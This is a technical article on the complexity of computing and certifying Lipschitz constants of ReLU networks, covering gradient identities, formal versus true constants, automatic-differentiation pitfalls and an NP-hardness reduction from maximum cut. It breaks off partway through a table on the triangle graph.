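# The computational complexity of certifying gradient norms and Lipschitz constants in neural networks

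## What is being computed, and what it means to certify it

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can amplify a change in its input. If the constant is 4, two inputs 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.4 apart, wherever the inputs lie. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down the underlying inequality in an 1864 study of Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant.

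Machine-learning researchers became interested in the Lipschitz constant because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. A small constant limits the effect of such alterations, and a proof that the constant is small covers every input, including untested ones. Every standard feed-forward network has a Lipschitz constant, but training by gradient descent does not reveal its value. How hard it is to compute that value, exactly or approximately, is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much time any algorithm must take to solve a given problem.

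### The network and its gradient

A ReLU network alternates affine maps with the function σ(z) = max(0, z), applied to each coordinate. With k hidden layers and a single output it computes

f(x) = w σ(W_k σ( … σ(W_1 x + b_1) … ) + b_k) + c,

where the W_i are matrices of weights, the b_i are vectors of biases, w is a row of output weights and c is a number. Authors count layers differently. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, include the output layer, so their "2-layer" network has one hidden layer. Depth here always means the number of hidden layers.

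Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron, and a neuron is active at an input if the number entering its ReLU is positive. The activation pattern at an input lists which neurons are active (1) and which are not (0). An active neuron passes its number on unchanged and an inactive one replaces it with zero, so as long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU layer acts as multiplication by a diagonal matrix D_i with the pattern's ones and zeros on its diagonal. What remains is a chain of affine maps, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

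∇f(x)ᵀ = w D_k W_k D_(k−1) W_(k−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1.

The biases do not appear in the product, though they help determine which pattern occurs at which inputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, also write the gradient as a sum over paths. Each path from input i to the output that runs only through active neurons contributes the product of its weights, and the i-th coordinate of the gradient is the sum of these products.

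A small network from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) illustrates the formula. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The rows of W_1 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1); the rows of W_2 are (−1, 1, −1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1); the output weights are (1, −1, 1). Where y > x > 0, the first two neurons of each layer are active and the third is not. D_1 therefore sets the third row of W_1 to zero, and multiplying the result by W_2 gives the rows (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). D_2 changes nothing, because the third row is already zero. The output weights combine the rows into (−1, 1) − (0, 1) = (−1, 0), so the network computes −x in this region.

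A linear region is a set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Stargalla and his co-authors found six non-equivalent definitions of the term in the literature, which give counts from three to seven on this one network. The definitions differ in whether they count pieces with no interior, such as a single line, and whether they merge pieces on which the network computes the same affine function. These differences do not affect the largest gradient, because regions with an interior cover the whole input space except for their boundaries, and merging pieces with equal gradients does not change the set of gradients.

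Computing the gradient at one input takes only one forward pass through the network, to find the activation pattern, and one backward pass, to multiply the matrices. But n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Far fewer may occur, though their number can still grow exponentially with the input dimension.

### The constant as a largest gradient norm

Measuring amplification requires a norm, which measures the size of an input change. The usual choices are ℓ2, the Euclidean length; ℓ∞, the largest change in any one coordinate; and ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. Given a norm, the global Lipschitz constant L(f) is the supremum of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖ over all pairs of different inputs. The local constant over a set of inputs is the same supremum with both points in the set. It never exceeds the global constant and may be much smaller, which makes it useful for claims about inputs near a single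 image.

We measure the gradient in the dual norm. For a vector a, the dual norm ‖a‖* is the largest value of a·h over all steps h of length at most 1, which is the most that a linear function with slope a can rise in one unit of movement. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. Hölder's inequality, |a·h| ≤ ‖a‖* ‖h‖, follows directly from the definition.

For a scalar piecewise linear function, L(f) equals M, the largest dual norm among the gradients of its linear regions. Froese and his co-authors include an elementary proof in two parts.

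- L(f) is at least M. Take a region whose gradient a has dual norm M, a point x in its interior, and a step h in the direction for which a·h = M‖h‖, short enough to stay inside the region. Then f(x + h) − f(x) = M‖h‖, so the ratio M really occurs.
- L(f) is at most M. Take any two points x and y. The straight segment between them crosses finitely many regions, which cut it into pieces. By Hölder's inequality the output changes by at most M times the length of each piece. The lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, and f is continuous, so |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ M‖x − y‖.

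The same argument works for local constants only if the set is convex, because the segment between any two points of the set has to stay in the set. Jordan and Dimakis state the identity for every open set, but their proof also integrates along this segment. The identity can fail on a non-convex set, even for the one-input network σ(x) − σ(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat elsewhere. On the union of the intervals (−1, 0) and (1, 2), its gradient is zero, but its outputs differ by 1 across a gap of length 1, so the local constant is 1. The identity holds in the usual applications because they use balls and boxes, which are convex.

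A similar identity holds for networks with several outputs, with a matrix norm of the Jacobian replacing the norm of the gradient. But a classifier's decision depends on the difference between two scores, which is a scalar function, so the scalar case covers most of what certification requires. The identity also reduces a question about infinitely many pairs of points to a search over finitely many regions.

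### A network with six regions

Take two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons, and

f(x) = σ(x1) + σ(x2 − x1) + σ(−x2).

The output weights are all 1, so the gradient at any point is the sum of the rows (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1) that belong to active neurons. The neurons switch on and off along the lines x1 = 0, x1 = x2 and x2 = 0, which meet at the origin and cut the plane into six wedges.

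| Wedge | Pattern | f on the wedge | Gradient | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < x2 < x1 | 100 | x1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 < x1 < x2 | 110 | x2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| x1 < 0 < x2 | 010 | x2 − x1 | (−1, 1) | √2 | 2 |
| x1 < x2 < 0 | 011 | −x1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| x2 < x1 < 0 | 001 | −x2 | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| x2 < 0 < x1 | 101 | x1 − x2 | (1, −1) | √2 | 2 |

The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is therefore √2, about 1.41. A step from (−1, 1) to (−2, 2) attains it because the output rises from 2 to 4 over a distance of √2. If we measure input changes in the ℓ∞ norm, the last column applies and the constant is 2, because moving both coordinates by 1 in opposite directions can change the output by 2. Under the ℓ1 norm, the constant is 1, the largest absolute entry in any of the gradients. Because the constant depends on the norm, a reported value means little unless the norm is stated.

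Three neurons allow eight patterns, but the table has only six. The pattern 000 occurs only at the origin, where the wedges meet and f has no gradient. No input produces 111, which would require x1 > 0, x2 > x1 and x2 < 0 together. Both missing patterns would contribute a gradient of zero, so including them would not change the maximum here. In other networks, the pattern with the largest calculated gradient can be one that never occurs.

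### What a certificate needs

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose that at some input the winning score is ahead of a rival's by 1, and that the difference between the two scores, as a function of the input, has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 4. Changing the input by δ can lower the difference by at most 4‖δ‖, so the difference is still at least 1 − 4‖δ‖. This bound is positive when ‖δ‖ is smaller than 0.25, which proves that the rival cannot overtake under any change that small, without searching over the possible changes.

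With more than two classes, one repeats the division for each rival class and keeps the smallest radius. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses this form in its training objective. Another version takes less computation because it uses a single constant L for the whole vector of scores. In ℓ2, the certified radius is then the margin divided by √2·L, because a move of length s in the space of scores can narrow the gap between two of them by as much as √2·s. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) attributes the idea of dividing the margin by the constant to work by Tsuzuku and colleagues from the same year. This radius is the largest that can be certified from only the scores at the input and the value of L, and *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives functions for which it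 is exact. Certifying a larger radius requires a smaller constant, a wider margin or more knowledge of the function.

The true constant is usually unavailable, so an estimate has to be used instead, and the result is guaranteed only if the estimate is not too low. If the true constant is 4 and the estimate is 8, the calculated radius is 0.125, which is half as large as it could have been but still correct. If the estimate is 2, the calculated radius is 0.5, but a change of length 0.25 may be enough to produce a tie with the rival class. This is why Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, call upper bounds more valuable. A certified upper bound is a number, however loose, with a proof that the true constant does not exceed it.

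Sampling cannot certify an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Evaluating the gradient at a thousand inputs and keeping the largest norm gives only a lower bound. In the six-wedge example, the two steep wedges fill half the plane, so a few random points would find them, but samples can miss the steep regions of other functions. For example, three neurons are enough to build a function of one variable that is zero except on an interval of width 1/4, where it rises and falls with slope 8. Froese et al. use such spikes in their proofs. If every sample falls outside the interval, every measured gradient is zero.

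Jordan and Dimakis measured the shortfall on networks small enough for exact computation. For networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, the largest gradient norm among random points was on average 42 per cent below the true local constant. For networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, it was 33 per cent below. In the margin calculation above, a 42 per cent shortfall would lower the constant from 4 to about 2.3 and falsely raise the claimed safe radius from 0.25 to 0.43.

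Gradient ascent does not solve this problem. The gradient is constant within each linear region, so its norm has no slope there for the search to follow. A practical search has to climb a substitute objective or move between neighbouring regions, and it may stop without having visited a steeper region. Such searches cannot certify an upper bound on their own, but they do give lower bounds, and a lower bound close to a certified upper bound shows that the upper bound is close to the true value.

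A certificate shows only that a network's decision is stable, so if the network misclassifies an input, the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for nearby inputs. Brau and his co-authors point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, while a linear classifier is easy to certify exactly, though the certified radius may be tiny. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, contrasts these guarantees with empirical defences such as adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs. This may well make the network more robust, but it doesn't prove that any decision is stable.

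### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory measures running time against N, the number of bits needed to write down the problem, which here consists of the network's weights and biases as rational numbers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of N, and the class P contains the yes/no problems that such algorithms solve. Computing the Lipschitz constant L(f) becomes a yes/no problem if we ask whether L(f) is at least a given number t. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem could also locate L(f) to any desired precision by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

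NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The problem "Is L(f) at least t?" is in NP, with an activation pattern as the proof. The checker uses a linear program to confirm that the inputs producing the pattern form a region with nonempty interior, computes the gradient on that region by matrix multiplication, and compares its norm with t.

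A problem is in coNP if every no-answer has a short proof. "Is L(f) at most t?" is such a problem, because a single region steeper than t proves that the answer is no. A certificate, however, has to prove that the answer is yes. Jordan and Dimakis show that for gradients in the ℓ1 norm, the NP and coNP versions of this question are among the hardest problems in their classes (NP-complete and coNP-complete). So unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some networks have true Lipschitz bounds for which no short proof exists.

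A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for it gives a wrong answer on some networks. NP-hardness does not establish which networks these are or whether they would be trained in practice.

Researchers prove that a problem is hard by using a reduction, a fast procedure that translates any instance of a problem known to be hard into an instance of the new one. Jordan and Dimakis, for example, translate a graph into a network whose largest gradient norm equals the size of the graph's largest set of vertices with no edges between them. A fast algorithm for computing Lipschitz constants would therefore also solve the graph problem quickly.

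The difficulty of computing L(f) exactly would matter less if L(f) were easy to approximate. An algorithm has approximation factor α if its answer is within a factor of α of L(f) on every input. For an upper bound, this means the answer lies between L(f) and α·L(f). With α = 2, the certified radius is at least half of what the true constant allows. Approximating L(f) within a factor of α is hard if it is hard to distinguish networks whose constant is at least t from networks whose constant is below t/α.

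Another hope is that the difficulty comes only from having many inputs. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) times a fixed power of N, where g may grow arbitrarily fast. Going through all the regions of a network with one hidden layer of n neurons takes time on the order of n^d times a polynomial, which is not fixed-parameter tractable because the exponent of n depends on d. With ten inputs, doubling the width can multiply the work by about a thousand. If a fixed-parameter algorithm had N³ as its second factor, doubling N would make it take about eight times as long, regardless of the number of inputs. The standard evidence against such an algorithm is a proof that the problem is W[1]-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph, with k as the parameter.

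The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with m variables in time 2^o(m), so the exponent must grow in proportion to m. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true/false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Assuming the ETH, one can prove explicit lower bounds on the time needed to compute the Lipschitz constant, for instance that no algorithm can replace the exponent d in n^d with one that grows more slowly than d.

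## Gradients the network has and gradients it only appears to have

Papers on the Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks do not all study the same number. The true constant L(f) is the largest gradient norm over the linear regions. Another candidate is the largest norm that automatic differentiation can return, written A(f) below. Automatic differentiation is the software that computes derivatives when a network is trained, and at some inputs it returns a gradient that the function does not have. Most algorithms for global bounds aim at the formal constant F(f), which is the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns, including those that no input produces. The three numbers always satisfy

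L(f) ≤ A(f) ≤ F(f),

and either inequality can be strict. A hardness proof or an approximation guarantee for one of them therefore need not hold for the others.

### Where the chain rule goes wrong

Automatic differentiation relies on the chain rule, which is valid for compositions of differentiable functions. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so the software has to pick a value for σ′(0). PyTorch and TensorFlow pick 0. *Optimal estimates for the ℓp-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke et al., 2025) proves that the chain rule gives the true gradient at almost every input, whichever value is picked. Every linear region with an interior therefore contains inputs at which the software computes the true gradient, so A(f) is at least L(f).

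The exceptions can be badly wrong. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals 2x − x on both sides of zero, so its slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, PyTorch sets both ReLU derivatives to zero and returns 2. Exactly one of the two ReLUs is active on either side of zero, but the chain rule differentiates them independently, which allows both to be inactive. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the work of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov, describes the same error for two occurrences of |t| that cancel. At t = 0, choosing slope 1 for one and −1 for the other gives 1 − (−1) = 2 instead of 0.

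Such inputs have probability zero if weights and inputs are arbitrary real numbers. But computers round numbers, and *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) cites an experiment in which a random ReLU network had a positive probability of hitting a switching point at a random input. Even rare inputs matter when the task is to find a maximum, because an optimiser will select the one input where the computed value is too large.

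### Clarke's generalized Jacobian

Frank Clarke's generalized Jacobian is a set that serves as the derivative of a function at a kink. At a point x, it contains the limits of the function's gradients along all sequences of differentiable points that converge to x, together with all weighted averages of those limits (their convex hull). For the ReLU at zero, the limits are 0 and 1, so the set is the interval [0, 1]. For the identity function, the set is {1} at every point, regardless of how the function is written.

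Jordan and Dimakis prove that the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the norm over all elements of the generalized Jacobians. The result assumes a convex domain, as does the one for ordinary gradients. Using generalized Jacobians instead of gradients does not raise the maximum. A norm is convex, so its maximum over a convex hull occurs at one of the points that generate the hull, and these points are limits of true gradients.

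An answer from automatic differentiation is therefore harmless if it lies in the generalized Jacobian, but the chain rule does not ensure this. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that Clarke's chain rule guarantees only that the generalized Jacobian lies inside the set the rule produces, which may be larger. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) proves that automatic differentiation returns an element of the generalized Jacobian for networks with bias parameters, provided that the values chosen at kinks are consistent. But that theorem covers the derivatives used in training, which are taken with respect to weights and biases, while Lipschitz constants depend on derivatives with respect to the input.

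### Networks in general position

Jordan and Dimakis found that the chain rule is reliable for inputs too when the network is in general position. The kernel of a neuron is the set of inputs at which the number entering its ReLU is zero. This set is a hyperplane in the first hidden layer and a bent hyperplane in later layers. A network with d inputs is in general position if any m of its kernels meet in a finite union of polytopes of dimension d − m, and do not meet at all if m exceeds d. With two inputs, two kernels may cross at a point, but three may not pass through the same point. The identity example is not in general position because it has one input and two kernels, both at zero.

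In a network in general position, an input that lies on m kernels touches 2^m linear regions, one for each way of switching the m neurons on or off. The proof is by induction on m. Without the deepest of these neurons, the other m − 1 give 2^(m−1) regions, and the deepest neuron's kernel cuts each of them in two. So if the software uses 0 or 1 for σ′(0) at each neuron, it obtains the gradient of one of the regions that touch the input. Fractional choices give averages of these gradients, and hence A(f) = L(f).

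Jordan and Dimakis state a stronger conclusion, that the set of possible answers is exactly the generalized Jacobian. This can fail with two hidden layers. Suppose three neurons switch at one input, and the first feeds into the other two with weights 1 and −1. The possible answers can take the form s₂a + s₃c + s₁(s₂ − s₃)v, where each s is between 0 and 1 and the vectors a, c and v are linearly independent. Both a + v and c are possible answers, but their midpoint is not, because it would require s₂ = s₃ = 1/2, which makes the v term zero. The set is therefore not convex, so it cannot be a generalized Jacobian, which is always convex. The identity A(f) = L(f) still holds because it needs only the averages.

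Almost every network is in general position, since the exceptions have measure zero among all settings of the weights and biases. An important exception is any network without biases that has more neurons than inputs, because all its kernels pass through the origin. In a network without biases, every ReLU input is zero at the origin. Each σ′(0) can be set freely there, so the chain rule's possible outputs cover every activation pattern, and A(f) is as large as F(f). Jordan and Dimakis do not draw this conclusion, but it affects their exact solver, LipMIP, which maximises over the chain rule's possible outputs and assumes general position.

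Perturbing a network slightly into general position and computing the constant of the result doesn't help either. If we replace σ(−x) in the identity example with σ(−x − ε) for a small positive ε, the output changes by at most ε at any input. But the two kernels are now separate, and both ReLUs are inactive between −ε and 0, so the new function has slope 2 there. This doubles the true constant, however small ε is.

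General position is sufficient but not necessary. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an exact criterion for networks with one hidden layer, at a point where all the neurons switch. The chain rule produces exactly Clarke's set if and only if the span of the weight vectors of neurons with positive output weights and the span for those with negative output weights intersect only at zero. The six-wedge network of the previous section satisfies the criterion even though it has three kernels through the origin, because it has no negative output weights. The identity written as σ(x) − σ(−x) does not, because both spans are the whole line.

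An algorithm can also work without the assumption. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) maximises over the possible slopes at actual inputs, treats the result only as an upper bound, and gets a lower bound from the true activation regions. It also proves that the slopes 0 and 1 suffice, so the upper bound becomes an optimisation problem with binary variables.

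### The formal constant

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, define the formal global Lipschitz constant by letting every neuron choose its slope independently. For a ReLU network,

F(f) = max ‖(w D_k W_k ⋯ D_1 W_1)ᵀ‖*,

where the maximum is over all diagonal matrices D_1, …, D_k with entries between 0 and 1. Entries of exactly 0 or 1 are enough. If all entries but one are fixed, the product is an affine function of the remaining entry, so its norm is convex in that entry and is largest at 0 or 1. Wang and his co-authors prove this for one hidden layer, and the argument just given covers any depth. The maximum is therefore over all 2ⁿ activation patterns of a network with n neurons. Since automatic differentiation always uses some choice of slopes between 0 and 1, A(f) cannot exceed F(f).

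The formal constant can be much larger than the true one, even with a single input. Consider the network with 2n neurons

f(x) = Σ from i = 1 to n of [σ(x − i) − σ(x − i − 1/2)].

Each bracket is zero up to x = i, rises with slope 1 for half a unit, and then stays at 1/2. The rises do not overlap, so f is a staircase of n ramps and its true constant is 1. The formal constant ignores where the neurons switch, so it includes the pattern in which all n neurons with output weight 1 are active and all n with output weight −1 are inactive, which gives a slope of n. For n ≥ 2 no input produces that pattern, because any x large enough to activate the last positive neuron also activates the first negative one. The 2n switching points cut the line into 2n + 1 intervals, so only 2n + 1 of the 4ⁿ patterns occur on an interval.

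| Function | True constant | Largest automatic derivative | Formal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Staircase with n ramps | 1 | 1 | n |
| Six-wedge network (ℓ2) | √2 | √2 | √2 |

The staircase is in general position, so automatic differentiation makes no error on it, and the entire gap between the formal and true Lipschitz constants comes from activation patterns that no input can produce. With 100 ramps, a certified radius based on the formal constant would be 100 times smaller than one based on the true constant.

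### What a bound can know without the biases

The formula for F(f) contains weights but no biases, and Wang and his co-authors observe that the true constant cannot be found without the biases. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, show how much the constant can depend on them. Their example network has one input and an even number d of neurons, with input weights of 1 and output weights that alternate between −1 and 1. If all the biases are 1, the neurons cancel and the function is zero. If the biases instead alternate between 1 and −1, the neurons with output weight −1 switch on at x = −1 and the others at x = 1. The slope between these points is −d/2, so changing only the biases raises the true constant from 0 to d/2.

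The observation can be sharpened into an equality that neither paper states: **for fixed weights, F(f) is the largest true constant that any choice of biases can produce.**

To prove it, take a pattern that attains the formal constant and fix any input, say the origin. Choose the first hidden layer's biases so that, at the origin, the number entering each ReLU is 1 if the neuron is active in the pattern and −1 if not. This determines the first layer's outputs at the origin, so we can choose the second layer's biases in the same way, and so on through the network. None of the numbers entering a ReLU is zero, so by continuity the pattern also holds at all inputs close to the origin. Its gradient is then a true gradient, with norm F(f). Conversely, whatever the biases are, every true gradient comes from one of the 2ⁿ patterns, so its norm is at most F(f).

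If an algorithm reads only the weights and returns a valid upper bound for every network, that bound must be at least F(f), because some network with the same weights has F(f) as its true constant. More computing time cannot lower the bound below F(f), since the input does not include the biases. This limit applies to the product of the layers' norms and to the usual semidefinite bounds on the formal constant, which, as Kuang and colleagues point out, have to assume worst-case biases. It also applies to newer methods that estimate the same quantity, such as *HiQ-Lip* (2025), which divides the work between quantum and classical computation.

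Dirksen and his co-authors provide the matching lower bound: a network's true constant is never smaller than that of the same network with all biases set to zero. Call the network without biases f₀. The rescaled function f(tx)/t has the same slopes as f, and it approaches f₀(x) as t grows because the biases become negligible. For fixed weights, the true constant therefore lies between L(f₀) and F(f), and each bound is attained for some choice of biases. For the staircase, these bounds are 0 and n.

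### When the two constants agree

If every activation pattern occurs on some open set of inputs, all formal gradients are true gradients and F(f) = L(f). With one hidden layer, this happens whenever the rows of W_1 are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input coordinates as hidden neurons. Whatever the biases, the equation W_1 x + b_1 = z then has a solution x for every vector z, so the numbers entering the ReLUs can have any combination of signs.

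An experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this case. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and computed its formal constant for ℓ∞ changes by trying all 65,536 patterns. Both the formal constant and the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs were 175.24. The true constant lies between these two values, so it equals the formal constant to the precision reported. Sixteen vectors in 784 dimensions are normally linearly independent, which would explain the agreement. But linear independence guarantees only that each pattern occurs somewhere in the input space, possibly far outside the range of real pixel values, so the local constant on valid images could be smaller.

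Independence in the first layer is not enough for deeper networks. Kuang and his co-authors give the example y = σ(1000x), z = σ(−1000y), where the first layer has a single row and is therefore trivially independent. Because y is never negative, z is always zero, even though the formal constant is a million. If the second neuron has a bias of 0.001, the network does reach that slope, since z falls from 0.001 to 0 as x goes from 0 to one billionth.

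Convex networks with one hidden layer have F(f) = L(f) even if most patterns never occur. None of the papers above proves this as a separate result, but the argument is short. Write f(x) = Σ u_i σ(w_i·x + b_i) with all u_i ≥ 0, and let S be the set of active neurons in a pattern that attains F(f). Its gradient is the sum of u_i w_i over S. By the definition of the dual norm, there is a step h of length 1 for which the sum of u_i (w_i·h) over S equals F(f). Now start anywhere and go far in the direction h. Eventually all neurons with w_i·h > 0 are active and all those with w_i·h < 0 are inactive. The function then rises at the rate

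Σ u_i σ(w_i·h),

taken over all neurons. This is at least F(f), since it includes every positive term of the sum over S and none of the negative ones. The true constant is therefore at least F(f), and it can't be more. Negative output weights would break the argument, because a neuron that switches on along h could then reduce the slope. In the staircase, each negative neuron cancels a positive one in just this way.

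### Turning the formal constant into a true one

For one hidden layer with output weights of any sign, the formal constant is still the true constant of some convex network g. We get g by replacing each term u_i σ(w_i·x + b_i) with σ(u_i w_i·x + u_i b_i), which moves the output weight inside the neuron. If u_i is positive, the term stays the same, because a positive factor can move inside the ReLU. If u_i is negative, the term becomes a different function that is active on the opposite side of the same hyperplane. The network g is convex because all its output weights are 1.

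An active neuron contributes u_i w_i to the gradient in both networks. Going through all patterns therefore produces the same list of formal gradients, and

F(f) = F(g) = L(g).

Wang and his co-authors use the same list in matrix form. They make the vectors u_i w_i the columns of a matrix A and write the formal constant as the maximum of ‖Ay‖* over vectors y of zeros and ones. The two steps above show that the formal constant is also the true constant of a convex network, though they do not interpret it that way.

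For the staircase, the conversion gives

g(x) = Σ from i = 1 to n of [σ(x − i) + σ(i + 1/2 − x)].

To the right of all the switching points, the first n neurons are active and the others are not, so g has slope n there. This slope is an ordinary gradient of g, although it was impossible in the staircase.

With one hidden layer, computing the formal constant of arbitrary networks is the same problem as computing the true constant of convex networks. Converting between them takes one multiplication per weight and bias and preserves the value exactly, so any algorithm, hardness proof or approximation factor for one problem also applies to the other.

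## Computing the exact constant with one hidden layer

For a convex network with one hidden layer, the true constant equals the formal constant, so there is no need to find out which activation patterns occur. The biases do not affect the global constant either, and the output weights can move inside the neurons. This leaves

f(x) = σ(a_1·x) + σ(a_2·x) + … + σ(a_n·x),

where a_i is the weight vector of neuron i. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix A, the constant is the largest value of ‖As‖* over vectors s of zeros and ones. Computing it means choosing some of the n vectors so that their sum is as long as possible. In the Euclidean norm, even this is NP-hard.

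### The constant as the radius of a zonotope

The zonotope Z of the vectors a_i is the set of all sums λ_1 a_1 + … + λ_n a_n in which each λ_i lies between 0 and 1. Its radius R is the largest distance from the origin to a point of Z. The identity to prove is

L(f) = R = max ‖As‖ over all s in {0, 1}ⁿ,

with Euclidean norms throughout. The following proof is the one that Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, give.

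A single neuron's output σ(a·x) is the largest value of λ(a·x) for λ between 0 and 1, reached at λ = 1 when a·x is positive and at λ = 0 when it is negative. Since f is a sum of neurons and each λ_i can be chosen separately, f(x) is the largest value of z·x over all points z of Z. Such a function is called the support function of Z.

To see that L(f) is at most R, take two inputs with f(x) ≥ f(y), and let z be a point of Z for which f(x) = z·x. Since f(y) ≥ z·y, the difference f(x) − f(y) is at most z·(x − y), which is at most R‖x − y‖. The reverse inequality, L(f) ≥ R, is immediate if R = 0. Otherwise, let z be a point of Z at distance R from the origin, and let u = z/R, a vector of length 1. Then f(0) = 0 and f(u) ≥ z·u = R, so moving from 0 to u, a step of length 1, raises the output by at least R.

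The last step is to replace the continuous λ_i with zeros and ones, using the same argument as for the slopes in the formal constant. The length of the sum is convex in each λ_i separately, so some farthest point of Z is a sum As with s in {0, 1}ⁿ.

Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, derive the identity from the linear regions instead. The vertices of Z correspond one to one to the linear regions of f, and each vertex is the gradient on its region. In the six-wedge network from the first section, the weight vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1). Six of their eight subset sums are the gradients in the table, which form the corners of a hexagon. The other two both equal the origin, which lies inside the hexagon. The corners farthest from the origin, (−1, 1) and (1, −1), are at distance √2. In every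 convex network with one hidden layer, a subset sum that is not a vertex is a weighted average of vertices, so its norm is at most the largest norm among the vertices.

Geometers and optimisation researchers studied the problem before anyone connected it with neural networks. Das and colleagues trace it under two other names. As the Longest Vector Sum problem, it has uses in clustering and signal processing. As a quadratic problem, it asks for the maximum of

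‖As‖² = sᵀAᵀAs

over vectors of zeros and ones.

### A reduction from maximum cut

The maximum cut problem (MAX-CUT) is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. These edges are the cut. Deciding whether a graph has a cut with at least k edges is NP-complete.

A graph translates into a network with one input for each edge and one hidden neuron for each vertex. Each edge has an arbitrary direction. The neuron for vertex v has weight 1 on each edge that leaves v, −1 on each edge that enters v, and 0 on all other edges. Every output weight is 1, and there are no biases. The matrix A, with a row for each edge and a column for each vertex, is the oriented incidence matrix of the graph.

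A vector s of zeros and ones now divides the vertices into two groups, those with s_v = 1 and those with s_v = 0. The row of A for an edge from u to v contains a 1 in column u, a −1 in column v and zeros elsewhere, so this edge's entry of As is s_u − s_v. The entry is 1 or −1 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 if both ends are in the same group. When we square the entries and add them up, each cut edge contributes 1:

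‖As‖² = number of cut edges.

By the zonotope identity, the Lipschitz constant of the network is the square root of the maximum cut.

A graph therefore has a cut with at least k edges exactly when L(f) ≥ √k. The yes/no version of the Lipschitz problem requires a rational threshold, and √k is usually irrational. But because every cut has a whole number of edges, any rational t with √(k−1) < t ≤ √k gives the same answer, such as t = 1.4 for k = 2. The two square roots differ by more than 1/(2√k), so a t with few digits is easy to find. The translation takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would also solve MAX-CUT in polynomial time.

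The input x can be read as a flow, where x_e is the amount that moves along edge e and a negative amount moves backwards. The input to the ReLU of vertex v is then the net outflow from v, meaning outflow minus inflow, and f(x) is the sum of the positive net outflows. This sum equals the largest net flow out of any group of vertices. Among vectors x of length 1, the one that sends the most flow out of a given group uses only the edges of the cut between that group and the other vertices, and loads them equally. If the cut has k edges, each carries 1/√k out of the group, and the total is k · 1/√k = √k.

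The weights in these hard networks are all 0, 1 or −1, and each input feeds just two neurons. MAX-CUT remains NP-hard on graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges, so computing the constant remains NP-hard even when each neuron receives only three inputs. But the number of inputs to the network grows with the graph, so the reduction does not show whether the problem is hard for networks with few inputs.

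### The triangle

The smallest graph whose maximum cut leaves out an edge is the triangle. Direct its edges from vertex 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, and call the flows along them x1, x2 and x3. Vertex 1 sends out x1 and receives x3, and the other two vertices follow the same pattern, so the network is

f(x) = σ(x1 − x3) + σ(x2 − x1) + σ(x3 − x2).

| Vertices in the first group | Gradient As | Cut edges | ℓ2 norm |
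|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | √2 |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | √2 |
| 3 | (0, −1, 1) | 2 | √2 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1, −1) | 2 | √2 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, −1, 0) | 2 | √2 |
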